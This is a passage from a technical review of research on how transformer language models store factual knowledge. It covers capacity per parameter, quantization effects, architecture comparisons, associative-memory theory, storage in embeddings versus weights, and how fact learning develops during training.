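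Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this and also tried lower precision, with 3-bit models and ternary models, whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1 times a scale. The table gives bits of knowledge per parameter. The last three columns are for models with about 27 million parameters. The last two differ in how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) decreases at the end.

| Precision | Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded after training | Paudel and Sheshappanavar, rounded after training | Same, low precision in training, long decay | Same, low precision in training, short decay |
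|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | no rounding | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| int8 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| int4 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| int3 | not tested | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | not tested | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The suggestion was right, as models trained at low precision kept 1.0 to 1.2 bits per parameter at 4 bits, whereas the rounding method from the earlier work left only 0.14. It is unclear why this is so much lower than the 0.7 found in the earlier work. Below 4 bits, none of the tested methods for rounding a finished model preserved a measurable amount. The 4-bit models even use memory more efficiently than the 8-bit models. With the short decay, they store roughly 0.3 bits of fact per bit of weight, compared with about 0.2 for the 8-bit models.

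The paper's main finding is what it calls *knowledge collapse*, which depends on the capacity ratio itself. With the usual long decay of the learning rate, the ternary models first reached about 0.34 bits per parameter, then lost most of that capacity before training ended. Larger models with larger tables did worse. Ternary models finished with 36% of the capacity of a 16-bit model at the smallest size and 6% at the largest. The collapse was much less visible in the loss. At the 27-million size, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was only about 1.6 times that of the 16-bit models, although measured capacity was eleven times lower.

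The cause was a narrow range of learning rates. When the researchers held the rate between 0.0001 and 0.0002 in healthy ternary models, all eight runs collapsed after 170 to 410 further exposures. The short decay does much better because it passes through this range quickly.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared collapsed checkpoints with healthy ones token by token. The models still predicted names, birth cities, and days and years of birth about as well as before. The entire increase in loss was on the birth month. The ternary models had never learned the months, and their guesses were already at chance before the collapse. During the collapse, the output weights for the twelve month tokens kept growing, so the models assigned higher and higher probabilities to guesses that had no basis. Giving all twelve months equal probability would produce a loss of 2.5 nats, but the collapsed models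 had losses between 6 and 16.

The capacity ratio adds up a person's values before any other step, so the huge negative credit for the birth month cancels the credit for everything the model still knows. No collapse occurred when the researchers removed the month from the biographies or made it predictable from the first name. The compression method showed no drop, with 0.557 bits for a healthy checkpoint and 0.567 for a collapsed one. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models lost, but their evidence suggests that it was very little at this model size. The instability is real, and extreme overconfidence about birth months makes a model worse, but "collapse" describes the change in the score better than any change in the facts stored in the weights.

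Even without collapse, the ternary models stored only about a quarter as much as the 16-bit ones. The paper has no explanation for the remaining gap.

### Loops, experts and gates

If the number of parameters sets the limit, using the same parameters more often shouldn't raise it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tested this with models that run their whole stack of layers several times before predicting a token. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on bioS with 1,000 exposures, some with one pass through the layers and some with four. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

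The loops did help with tasks that combine stored facts. This result from invented biographies has at least a rough counterpart in the group's full-sized models, which trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of ordinary data. Extra loops clearly improved those models' scores in benchmark categories that need reasoning, but helped much less in categories that mostly need knowledge.

*Mixture-of-experts* models can evidently store almost as many facts per parameter as ordinary models, although each token uses only a fraction of their parameters. In each layer, they replace the MLP with a set of smaller ones, the experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which use 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Counting all parameters, capacity per parameter was 1.3 times lower than in an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures to each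 fact, and 1.5 times lower after 100.

After 1,000 exposures, nearly all the differences between ordinary designs disappeared. LLaMA and Mistral models reached 2 bits per parameter, as GPT-2 did, and so did a GPT-2 without any MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore compared architectures at 100 exposures, where GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral. They then changed LLaMA back into GPT-2 one component at a time and found that, for all but the smallest models, the *gated MLP* was the component that mattered. A standard MLP computes $V\sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A gated one computes $V(\sigma(W_1x)\cdot(W_2x))$, in which one set of numbers scales the other. Gated MLPs are harder to train, and LLaMA largely caught up with GPT-2 when it used standard ones.

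A later instalment of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers* (2025), turns this test into one of five synthetic tasks for comparing architectures. The Canon layers of the title are small additions that mix into each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and the model learns the weights $w_k$. At 100 exposures, Canon layers raised the capacity of LLaMA-style models by 10–15%, recovering about half of the capacity lost to the gated MLP. Models that replace attention with a running summary of the text, which takes less compute, stored about 40% more than transformers when both had Canon layers, but they were much worse at multi-step reasoning.

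Calling any of this capacity is misleading, because if two designs reach the same level after 1,000 exposures but different levels after 100, the test measures how fast they learn. Allen-Zhu likewise describes results on the synthetic tasks in general as differences in the speed of acquiring a skill. Speed is worth comparing, since most facts in real text are rare, but it is more sensitive to details of the set-up. For mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts at 100 exposures, the earlier paper reports a loss of 1.5 times, while the later one reports that they may acquire ten times less than ordinary models. The ranking needs outside confirmation, since one entry can change this much between papers.

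Real pretraining has so far provided little evidence on whether gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts models learn facts more slowly. Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. At that scale, a different random start or order of the data could shift benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as many of the differences between architectures. The paper lists the synthetic results that reappeared in real pretraining, such as the benefit of Canon layers for models without position information, but slower learning of facts isn't among them. Gated MLPs also did slightly better than standard ones on the synthetic reasoning tasks, so a developer who removed them to store rare facts faster might make the model worse at reasoning. For now, the claim that gated MLPs slow down the learning of facts is well supported for biographies and untested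 for anything larger.

### Evidence from models trained on real text

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many parameters their models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the best-known attempt to relate knowledge and size in existing models, proposes estimating the number from how many obscure facts a model has stored. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution, or a computer scientist's research field and a paper or system they worked on. Such facts can't be derived from anything else, so a model that hasn't stored them has to guess.

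Li calibrated the test on 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Estimates of an individual model's size are much rougher. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so a model estimated at 100 billion parameters could plausibly have anywhere from 33 to 300 billion.

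Two further results agree with the synthetic experiments. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41), as one would expect if parameters store facts even when they are inactive. Release date made no detectable difference to how many obscure facts models of a given size could recall, although small new models often match large old ones on general benchmarks.

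These results support the idea that storage grows with size, but they can't show how many bits a parameter holds. If every model stored half as many bits per parameter as it actually does, all the scores would be lower, but a straight line could fit them just as well. Converting a score into bits requires knowing how many facts of each kind the training text contained and how often each appeared, and nobody knows this for real text. Li doesn't try to measure the number and takes a range of 2 to 4 bits from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues. The straight line against the *logarithm* of size doesn't directly reflect the linear growth in the synthetic experiments either. Its shape depends on how rare the facts in each tier are. The threefold interval is also far too wide to reveal a difference of 30% between two kinds of MLP.

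The fit probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. While building the test, Li used a series of reference models of increasing capability and dropped any question that a more capable model got wrong and a less capable one got right. Li did this to remove ambiguous questions, but the filter also favours questions on which stronger models, usually the larger ones, do better.

An independent study without such a filter found the same trend with more scatter. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones to some with fewer than 50 publications. An automated system then checked the authors, titles, years and other details against databases. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted

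$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, which stands in for how much the training text said about it. Size and topic together accounted for 60% of the variation. Within a single family of models the figure was 74% to 94%, though each family had only three to six members. Larger models gave more accurate references, and so did models of any size on topics with more literature. But $S$ mixes up how many facts a topic has with how often each one appears, so this formula can't yield a number of bits either.

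A more basic obstacle to applying the figure of 2 bits per parameter to real models is that models trained on real text also use their parameters for things other than storing facts. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, the amount that models memorised about particular passages at first rose with the amount of text, as it had with random tokens. Once there was more text than the models could hold, this amount fell, and the models began to improve on text they had never seen. A model trained only on biographies can use nearly all its capacity to store the table. The estimate of 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model, extrapolated from biography models about one-fourteenth its size, is therefore best read as what such a model could hold if it did little else.

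## Where the facts are stored: weight matrices or entity embeddings

Bits per parameter is an average over the whole model, so it doesn't show which parameters hold the facts. The facts could be stored in the attention and MLP weights, which would map "Mara Voss, birth city" to "Princeton". Or they could be stored in the embedding table, in which case the vector for Mara Voss would already encode "Princeton" and the rest of the network would only have to extract it. Theorists have proved results about both accounts, and an experimenter can push a small model towards either one.

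### A matrix that returns values

The simplest *associative memory* is a single matrix. Take one column of the table, the birth cities, and give every person a key vector $k$ and every city a value vector $u$. For each fact, form the outer product $u k^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $u_a k_b$. Then add up these matrices:

$$W=\sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the birth city of person $x$. To look up person $q$, multiply $W$ by that person's key:

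$$W k_q=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,(k_x\cdot k_q)$$

The lookup returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the key in the query. A key of length 1 has a dot product of exactly 1 with itself and, ideally, close to 0 with the other keys. The answer is the city whose vector has the largest dot product with this sum.

Suppose the keys have only two numbers each: (1, 0) for Mara Voss, (0, 1) for Mara Okafor and (0.6, −0.8) for Tobias Voss. Princeton is (1, 0) and Lyon is (0, 1). Adding the three outer products gives

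$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by Mara Voss's key gives (1, 0.6), a score of 1 for Princeton and 0.6 for Lyon, so the memory correctly returns Princeton. The 0.6 is interference from Tobias Voss, whose key points partly in the same direction as hers. Mara Okafor's key gives (0, 0.2), so the memory correctly returns Lyon, but only by 0.2. Tobias Voss's key gives (0.6, 0.2), so the memory wrongly returns Princeton. His own fact adds 1 to Lyon, but Mara Okafor's subtracts 0.8 because her key points partly in the opposite direction to his, and Mara Voss's adds 0.6 to Princeton.

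If each key had three numbers, the keys could all be at right angles and the interference would vanish. But a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ vectors at right angles, so a matrix with $d^2$ parameters would hold just $d$ facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix can store far more facts if the keys and values are random. Two random vectors of length 1 overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, with either sign. Each of the other facts therefore changes a wrong value's score by about $1/d$ (key overlap times value overlap), and $N$ such contributions with random signs add up to roughly $\sqrt N/d$. The right value scores about 1, so interference stays small until $N$ gets close to $d^2$, the number of parameters. The exact theorem includes some logarithmic factors, because the right value must score higher than every wrong value, not just a typical one. A single step of gradient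 descent on a simple loss produces this matrix.

This result requires every person to have a different value, but many people share a birth city. If $c$ people share a city, the interference from their keys adds up to about $\sqrt{c/d}$ in that city's score. In bioS, with 100,000 people and 200 cities, $c$ is about 500. With vectors of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, the interference is about 0.8 for each of the 199 wrong cities, and some of them will score higher than the right one. When values repeat, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to around $d$ facts.

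An MLP is less vulnerable. Its first matrix and nonlinearity turn the key into a longer list of features, and its second matrix is an associative memory for those features. With suitable weights, this raises every overlap to a power. Squaring is enough to fix the small example. For Tobias Voss, Princeton now gets 0.6² = 0.36, while Lyon gets 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, and the other two answers stay right. In a larger table, most overlaps are small, and squaring makes them much smaller, turning 0.1 into 0.01. Nichani and colleagues show that an MLP of width $m$ can store close to $m \times d$ facts, which is again proportional to its number of parameters.

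### The theorem for a whole transformer layer

A query to a transformer contains both an entity and an attribute, and Nichani's task mixes them with noise tokens. The proof assigns each attention head a group of entity and attribute tokens and sets its weights so that it attends only to those. The facts can then be stored in either part of the layer, the attention weights or the MLP.

- **Attention.** The heads' output weights add up the values in the person's row and those in the attribute's column, the method described earlier for attributes with separate values.
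- **MLP.** The attention heads pass on the two token vectors added together, and the MLP maps each of these sums to its answer.

For $S$ entities and $R$ attributes, a one-layer transformer can get all $S \times R$ facts right if the number of either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grows about linearly with the number of facts. The heads together also need about $S+R$ dimensions to separate the relevant tokens from noise, and the MLP must be at least about as wide as the number of facts that share a single value. Nichani and colleagues also prove, by a counting argument like the one for the capacity ratio, that no design can do much better.

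They then trained models of many shapes and searched for the largest table each could learn to 99% accuracy. The size of this table grew linearly with the total number of parameters. On a table of 32 entities and 32 attributes, a model could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention parameters, and vice versa, as long as it had enough attention to filter out the noise. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a GPT-2 without MLP layers still stores about 2 bits per parameter. At least for invented tables, MLPs aren't the only part of a transformer that can store facts.

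The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses what gradient descent finds from a limited number of training sequences, and shows that under certain conditions it reaches the same near-optimal capacity. Both analyses keep the embeddings fixed, so the facts can only be stored in the weights. Nichani and colleagues give every token a random embedding and count only the layer's own parameters, because the layer stands for one component of a large network, and one component can't redesign embeddings that the whole network uses.

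### Measuring a table by its rank

Counting facts treats every cell as a separate item, but some tables have patterns that make them easier to store. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) proposes a measure from linear algebra that takes such patterns into account. It represents the table as a three-dimensional array with axes for entities, attributes and values, containing a 1 wherever a fact holds and a 0 everywhere else. The *tensor rank* of the table is the smallest number of simple arrays that add up to this array, where a simple array is the product of one vector along each axis.

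In the small table from the start, "Mara Okafor and Tobias Voss, birth city, Lyon" and "Mara Voss and Tobias Voss, employer, Halden Shipping" are simple boxes that each cover two facts. Adding one box each for Princeton and Northgate Foods covers all six facts with four boxes. No smaller number is enough, so the rank is 4. Wong's example has eight facts but rank 5, because two of its three people live in the country where they were born, so part of the pattern for one attribute can be reused for the other.

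An attention layer defines a box of the same shape, filled with the scores it gives each value for each query. Wong estimates a lower bound on the rank of this box as the embedding dimension plus the number of heads times the dimension of each head's value vectors. The dimension of the query and key vectors doesn't affect the estimate, because those weights determine only where a head attends. The obvious guess is that a layer can memorise a table if the rank of its box is at least the rank of the table.

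Wong tested this guess on 3,947 pairs of tiny attention layers and random tables with up to 200 facts, and found it only partly right. When the right value only needed the highest score, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorised tables of rank 80, because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step that can raise the rank enormously. When the right value needed a probability of at least 0.95, layers memorised tables of about one to two times their own rank. At 0.99, they failed even on tables below their own rank. How much rank limits memorisation therefore depends on how confident the answers have to be. As predicted, for a given number of parameters, layers memorised more if they had larger value vectors and smaller query and key vectors.

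For large tables of invented people, rank is a poor measure of how much storage the facts need. Wong proves that the rank can't exceed the number of distinct values, summed over the attributes. For birth city, university, major and employer in bioS, that limit is 200 + 300 + 100 + 263 = 863, whether the table has ten thousand people or ten million. Each simple box can cover thousands of people, and the rank doesn't count the information needed to specify which ones. The rank has more to do with how wide a layer must be than with how many parameters the facts take up.

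### MLPs built to hold a given table

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee for the MLP in Nichani's theorem exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor equal to the eleventh power of a logarithm, which is over ten billion for 4,096 facts. The paper presents a construction that avoids this excess and calculates the weights directly from the facts, with no training.

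Dugan and colleagues start from a gated MLP whose gate has random, fixed weights, so the output depends linearly on the remaining input weights. Making the MLP return a chosen number for each of $K$ keys then means solving $K$ linear equations, which is nearly always possible with about $K$ free parameters. Returning a full value vector of $d$ numbers this way would take about $d$ parameters per fact. They therefore use a random projection to compress the value vectors to a length proportional to $\log V$, where $V$ is the number of values. The MLP's output matrix expands the short vectors again, accurately enough that the right value still scores highest. The MLP then needs only about $\log V$ parameters per fact, in line with the minimum.

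The required MLP size also depends on how crowded the value vectors are. If the vectors for Princeton and Lyon point in almost the same direction, the MLP's output has to be very precise to tell them apart. A measure of this crowding predicted the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs with an R² above 0.97.

In experiments, these MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani's construction. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than these, although their size grew at the same rate with the number of facts. When gradient descent found the compressed vectors and the weights within the same two-step design, the gap narrowed to about four times. The design therefore explains how storage grows with size, but trained MLPs store more facts per parameter.

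A memory is of little use to a transformer unless attention can query it. Dugan and colleagues put an MLP that already stored facts into a one-layer transformer, froze it, and trained the rest of the model to find a key among junk tokens and output its value. To check that the facts came from the MLP, they replaced it with one that held different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy. They had to remove the residual connections and fix some of the attention weights to get this result, which leaves a transformer few other places to store facts. The experiment shows that an MLP can serve as a replaceable store of facts, but not that ordinary training produces one.

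It also revealed a trade-off. Rescaling the embeddings so that they spread more evenly in all directions lets an MLP store a larger share of the table, but the transformer then retrieves a smaller share of what the MLP holds. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, trace such failures to the *margin*, the difference between the score of the right value and that of its closest competitor. For an MLP of width $m$ that holds $F$ facts and squares the overlaps, as in the small example, they prove that with evenly spread random embeddings

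$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ 1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

with some constant $C$. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the square root is the interference from all the others. An MLP stores the table as soon as every margin is above zero. But attention delivers a slightly distorted key, mixed with traces of other tokens, and a fact with a tiny margin doesn't survive that. Mara Okafor's birth city had a margin of only 0.2 in the two-by-two matrix. In the experiments of Garcia and colleagues, a transformer could use an inserted MLP reliably only once its smallest margin was well above zero. They show that the usable number of facts still grows almost in proportion to the parameters, provided the distortion stays within bounds.

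The word "Hebbian" in the title refers to memories made by adding up outer products, which are named after a rule for learning in the brain. Garcia and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any MLP as such a memory after rescaling its features, provided those features vary enough over the chosen examples. The result is useful for calculating margins, but because it holds whatever the MLP computes, it is not evidence that trained models store facts this way.

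### The row inside the embedding

Ravfogel and colleagues let training change the embeddings, and the facts are then stored very differently. In what they call the *geometric* account, an entity's vector is a superposition of the vectors for all its values, and the MLP only selects the one that answers the query.

Their construction is simple enough to carry out by hand. Take the harder table from earlier, in which two attributes share their values: Mara Voss was born in Princeton and lives in Lyon, and Tobias Voss was born in Lyon and lives in Princeton. Let Princeton be (+1, −1) and Lyon (−1, +1). Mara Voss's embedding is her row of the table, with a zero at the end:

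> (+1, −1, −1, +1, 0)

The embedding for "home city", the second attribute, is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Attention adds the two vectors, which gives (+1, −1, −1, +1, 2). The MLP then processes the blocks one at a time. For block $\ell$ and a query about attribute $j$, it computes $g = 2\,|j-\ell|$ and replaces every entry $v$ of the block with

$$\max(0,\,v-g)\;-\;\max(0,\,-v-g)$$

In the home-city block, $g$ is 0 and every entry stays the same. In the birth-city block, $g$ is 2, so both terms are zero and every entry becomes 0. This leaves (−1, +1), which encodes Lyon. For Tobias Voss, the same weights would return Princeton. The MLP contains only a rule for picking a block and no information about either person.

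With $N$ possible values, each value needs a code clearly different from the others. Random strings of +1 and −1 are long enough at length $6\log_2 N$, and $R$ attributes need $R$ such strings. By the theorem, a one-layer transformer with embedding dimension $6R\log_2 N+1$ and an MLP of width proportional to $R\log N$ gets every fact right. In another version, attention does the selecting and no MLP is needed.

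The model stores its $N\times R$ facts in the entity embeddings rather than in the MLP weights. The size of the MLP grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but the embedding table has one row per entity, and each row has about $R\log N$ numbers. That makes about $NR\log N$ numbers in total, the same order as the information in the table of facts. This doesn't contradict Nichani's theorem, which excludes the embeddings from its count. Storing facts in the embeddings may reduce the compute needed to run a model, because a model looks up only one row of the embedding table per token but multiplies by every weight in its MLP.

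### What training does with learned and frozen embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such a solution by training one-layer transformers on their table of 4,096 subjects, with embeddings of 32 to 768 dimensions. They trained two versions of each model, one with trainable embeddings and one with the subjects' input embeddings frozen at random values, as in Nichani's analysis. In the frozen version, the output weights, attention and MLP could still learn.

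With learned embeddings, the model could learn every fact using 128 dimensions, for any number of relations up to 16. The model with frozen embeddings could also learn every fact, but it needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. Because the MLP's width was four times the embedding dimension, this meant about 2.1 million MLP weights instead of about 131,000.

The gap widens with the size of the table. Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of relations at eight and increased the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, the embedding dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP had a fixed width, and roughly with the square root if the MLP grew along with the embeddings. In both frozen cases, the number of MLP weights grows roughly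 in proportion to the number of facts.

Arithmetic also suggests that the embeddings store the facts. With 16 relations and only 64 dimensions, the model with learned embeddings got 99% of the 65,536 facts right. These facts amount to roughly 690,000 bits. To hold them in its roughly 33,000 weights, the MLP would have had to store about 21 bits per weight, whereas biography models store about 2. The input and output embeddings together had about 524,000 parameters, a much more plausible size for storing this many facts.

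Four further tests examine the mechanism itself.

For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from subject embeddings to value vectors on some of the subjects, then tested it on the others. With learned embeddings and enough dimensions, the map predicted the right value almost every time, so the embeddings encode a relation's values in the same way for all subjects. With frozen embeddings, it did no better than chance.

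**Changing one value.** They then used the linear map to calculate the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace its value for one relation. When they made this change, the model gave the new value for that relation, and its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same.

To replace the whole table, the researchers froze the trained MLP, drew new random facts and calculated embeddings that would encode them. The model got a substantial share of the new facts right without retraining. An MLP that had stored the old facts would have scored at chance, and the models with frozen embeddings did drop to about chance.

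A model with too few dimensions has to store the blocks in overlapping space, so it should confuse one of a subject's values with another. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions, such confusions made up 78–84% of the errors. The 48-dimension model described earlier gave on average 36% of its probability to the right value and 34% to the subject's other values. When it was wrong, the right value typically ranked third out of 4,096.

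The analysis of mistakes is the least decisive of these tests. At about the same accuracy, 39% of the errors made by a model with frozen embeddings were also of this kind, far more than chance would produce. An associative memory would be prone to them too, because the keys for "Mara Voss, birth city" and "Mara Voss, home city" share the part for Mara Voss and so overlap strongly. The two kinds of storage differ in how often the confusion occurs. Replacing the whole table provides much stronger evidence because it directly tests whether the MLP contains any particular facts.

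### Linear structure in pretrained models

There was evidence of a similar structure in real language models before anyone had a theorem to explain it. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the model's vector for an entity, $s$, and the vector from which it predicts the answer, $o$. Between the two lie many layers of attention and MLPs. They asked whether, for one relation at a time, a single linear map could stand in for all of this:

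$$o \approx W_r\,s + b_r$$

They estimated $W_r$ and $b_r$ from the model's derivatives on a few examples. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the two tests for such a map. The map is *faithful* if it leads to the same first token as the full model for a new entity. For example, a faithful map for "city in country" turns Paris into France. The map is *causal* if it can be inverted to calculate a change to $s$ that makes the model give a different answer.

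The maps beat random guessing for every relation and were faithful for most. They did poorly on some, such as a company's chief executive, where the model apparently does something more complicated. They also did poorly when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the entity's raw embedding, before the first layers had processed it. Those layers produced most of the linear structure.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested a stricter version on five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Their data covered 42 relations and 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, which they collected by prompting the language model Claude to list only well-documented entities. Their probe predicts the output vector for the answer's first token from the entity's vector, and they tested it on entities left out of its training data. Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding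 of this kind, and Ravfogel and colleagues attribute their own success to more data per relation and a different training objective.

The probes were scored by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The raw embeddings scored 0.44 for people. In most models the score rose through the middle layers and then levelled off.

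Because a language model had compiled these facts, the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata facts. They kept only the facts that each model could recall. In three models, the probe ranked the right token first for 53–55% of the facts, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common value. It did so for about 85% of the facts about which languages a person speaks, but for about a third of those about place of birth.

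That difference is a reason for caution, because languages are easy to guess from other information about a person, often from the name alone, while birth cities are not. A probe might read "Italian" from a vector and turn that into "Rome" even if the vector contains no trace of the actual birth city. This can't happen in a table of random facts, so a successful readout there shows that the fact itself is present. In real data, the baseline of guessing the most common value doesn't rule out such shortcuts. They could also explain part of the raw embeddings' surprisingly good score.

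The larger gap between the two settings is in the causal evidence. In the small transformers, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the embeddings and saw the answers change, and they showed that the frozen MLP works on facts it wasn't trained on. In the pretrained models, they showed only that a probe can read an attribute from a vector, which, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish that the model uses it. The causality test for linear maps goes somewhat further because it intervenes in a real model. But it changes a vector that has already passed through several layers, so it can't show whether the facts came from the embedding table or from those layers' weights.

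### When a name has several tokens

The purely geometric account fails for most real entities because they have no embedding of their own. "Mara Voss" is at least two tokens. Mara Okafor shares one of them and Tobias Voss the other, so neither token's embedding can contain Mara Voss's row. The model could add separate contributions from "Mara" and "Voss", and this would work for the three people in the small table. But if there were a fourth person, Tobias Okafor, also born in Princeton, each first name and each surname would occur once with Princeton and once with Lyon, and no sum of separate contributions could get all four birthplaces right.

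Parameter counts for biographies on the scale of bioS support the same conclusion. Everyone in bioS is named from a pool of 1,800 first, middle and last names. Even with 2,000 numbers per embedding, these names would account for only 3.6 million parameters. A table of 10 million people has about 476 million bits of attributes, or more than 130 bits for each of these parameters. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned tables of this size at about 2 bits per parameter overall. Nearly all the facts must therefore have been stored in the attention and MLP weights, or at least outside the name embeddings.

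Ravfogel and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about their 4,610 real entities. Each word was one token, so names often had several. The model recalled 99.4% of the facts in a sample, and a linear probe on the averaged embeddings of a name's tokens found the right answer 71% of the time. When every entity had a single token, a similar experiment gave over 97%. With so few entities, many words occur in only one name, and real attributes are partly predictable from words, which helps explain why the probe reached 71% even though some names share tokens.

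In the standard account of recall in deeper models, the two accounts can describe successive stages. Early layers would look up an entity's attributes in an associative memory in the weights. The resulting vector at the last token of the name would resemble the superposition in Ravfogel's embeddings, and later layers would select from it. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes this combination and provides some support for it. In seven pretrained models, a measure of how much the early and middle layers had enriched an entity's vector predicted which relations would have a faithful linear map. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how many entities share a value and how common the answer's token is.

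It also fits the earlier evidence from Geva and colleagues, who found far fewer words related to an entity in its vector after they switched off early MLPs. On this reading, the invented single-token table roughly matches a real model in the form of the enriched vector, but not in where the facts are stored. The small transformer looks this vector up, while a real model has to build it from its weights each time a name appears.

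## How facts are learned during training, and what frequency changes

A transformer with random initial parameters holds no facts and has no attention pattern for looking them up. Zucchet and colleagues tracked how both develop in a model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. In the default run, they trained it on 64,000 invented people for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, so each person appeared about 32 times, each time in a new combination of sentences. The attribute loss on held-out templates fell in three phases.

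1. **Value statistics.** Within a short time, the model learns which values each attribute can have. It continues "Mara Voss is a native of" with some city or other, and its loss reaches the no-knowledge baseline.
2. **Plateau.** The loss then stays at the baseline. The model still gets almost no complete value right.
3. **Individual facts.** Finally the loss drops below the baseline, and the model gradually learns which value belongs to which person.

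The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the model seems to need about the same number of exposures per person before it starts learning about anyone. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention.

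Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The statistical explanation is that a single biography can't show that Princeton goes with Mara Voss in particular, so the model has to see several biographies of her to learn the link. The optimisation explanation is that the model may be at a *saddle point*, where the loss surface is nearly flat and each training step changes little. They take the almost linear growth of the plateau as support for the statistical explanation.

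### What the model learns during the plateau

During the plateau, the loss hardly changes, but the attention patterns do. Suppose the model is training on "Mara Voss is a native of Princeton". The error arises at "of", where the model has to predict "Princeton". To store the fact in an MLP at "Voss", the error has to travel back to that position through attention, the only path between positions. If "of" attends about equally to all the earlier words, much of the error goes to "is a native", which precedes hundreds of different cities in other biographies. Most of the resulting adjustments cancel out, and only a diluted error reaches the name. Once attention focuses on the name, the error reaches the MLPs that can store the fact. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model needs the plateau to build this connection.

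They tested the idea with *attention patching*. They trained a reference model and saved copies at several stages. Then they trained a second model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention weights in every layer with those that one of the saved copies computed for the same text. The second model still had to learn everything else.

The second model had no plateau when it used attention from a copy of the reference model saved after the plateau. It learned more slowly with attention from earlier copies, and most of the improvement from copy to copy came during the reference model's plateau. Attention from the copies saved at steps 500 and 1,000 was even worse than attention from an untrained model. By then the reference model had learned to attend to the words that identify the attribute, which is enough to predict value statistics, and it attended less to names.

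Measurements of the attention weights fit this explanation. When the model predicts the first token of a value, its attention to the name starts low and rises throughout the plateau. The attention that gathers the parts of a name at its last token forms within a few hundred steps, so it can't explain the plateau's length. The experiments show that the plateau depends on attention, and they count against a purely statistical explanation, because the second model saw each person no more often than the first. They don't prove that the attention from the value to the name is responsible, because the measurements are only correlations and patching replaces all the attention at once.

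Nichani and colleagues derived the same order of learning mathematically, for their sequences of bare tokens. They simplified the transformer to a single attention head without the softmax (the step that makes attention weights add up to 1) and put all the embeddings at right angles. The score of an answer $a$ is then

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{z} q(z)\,V(a,z)$$

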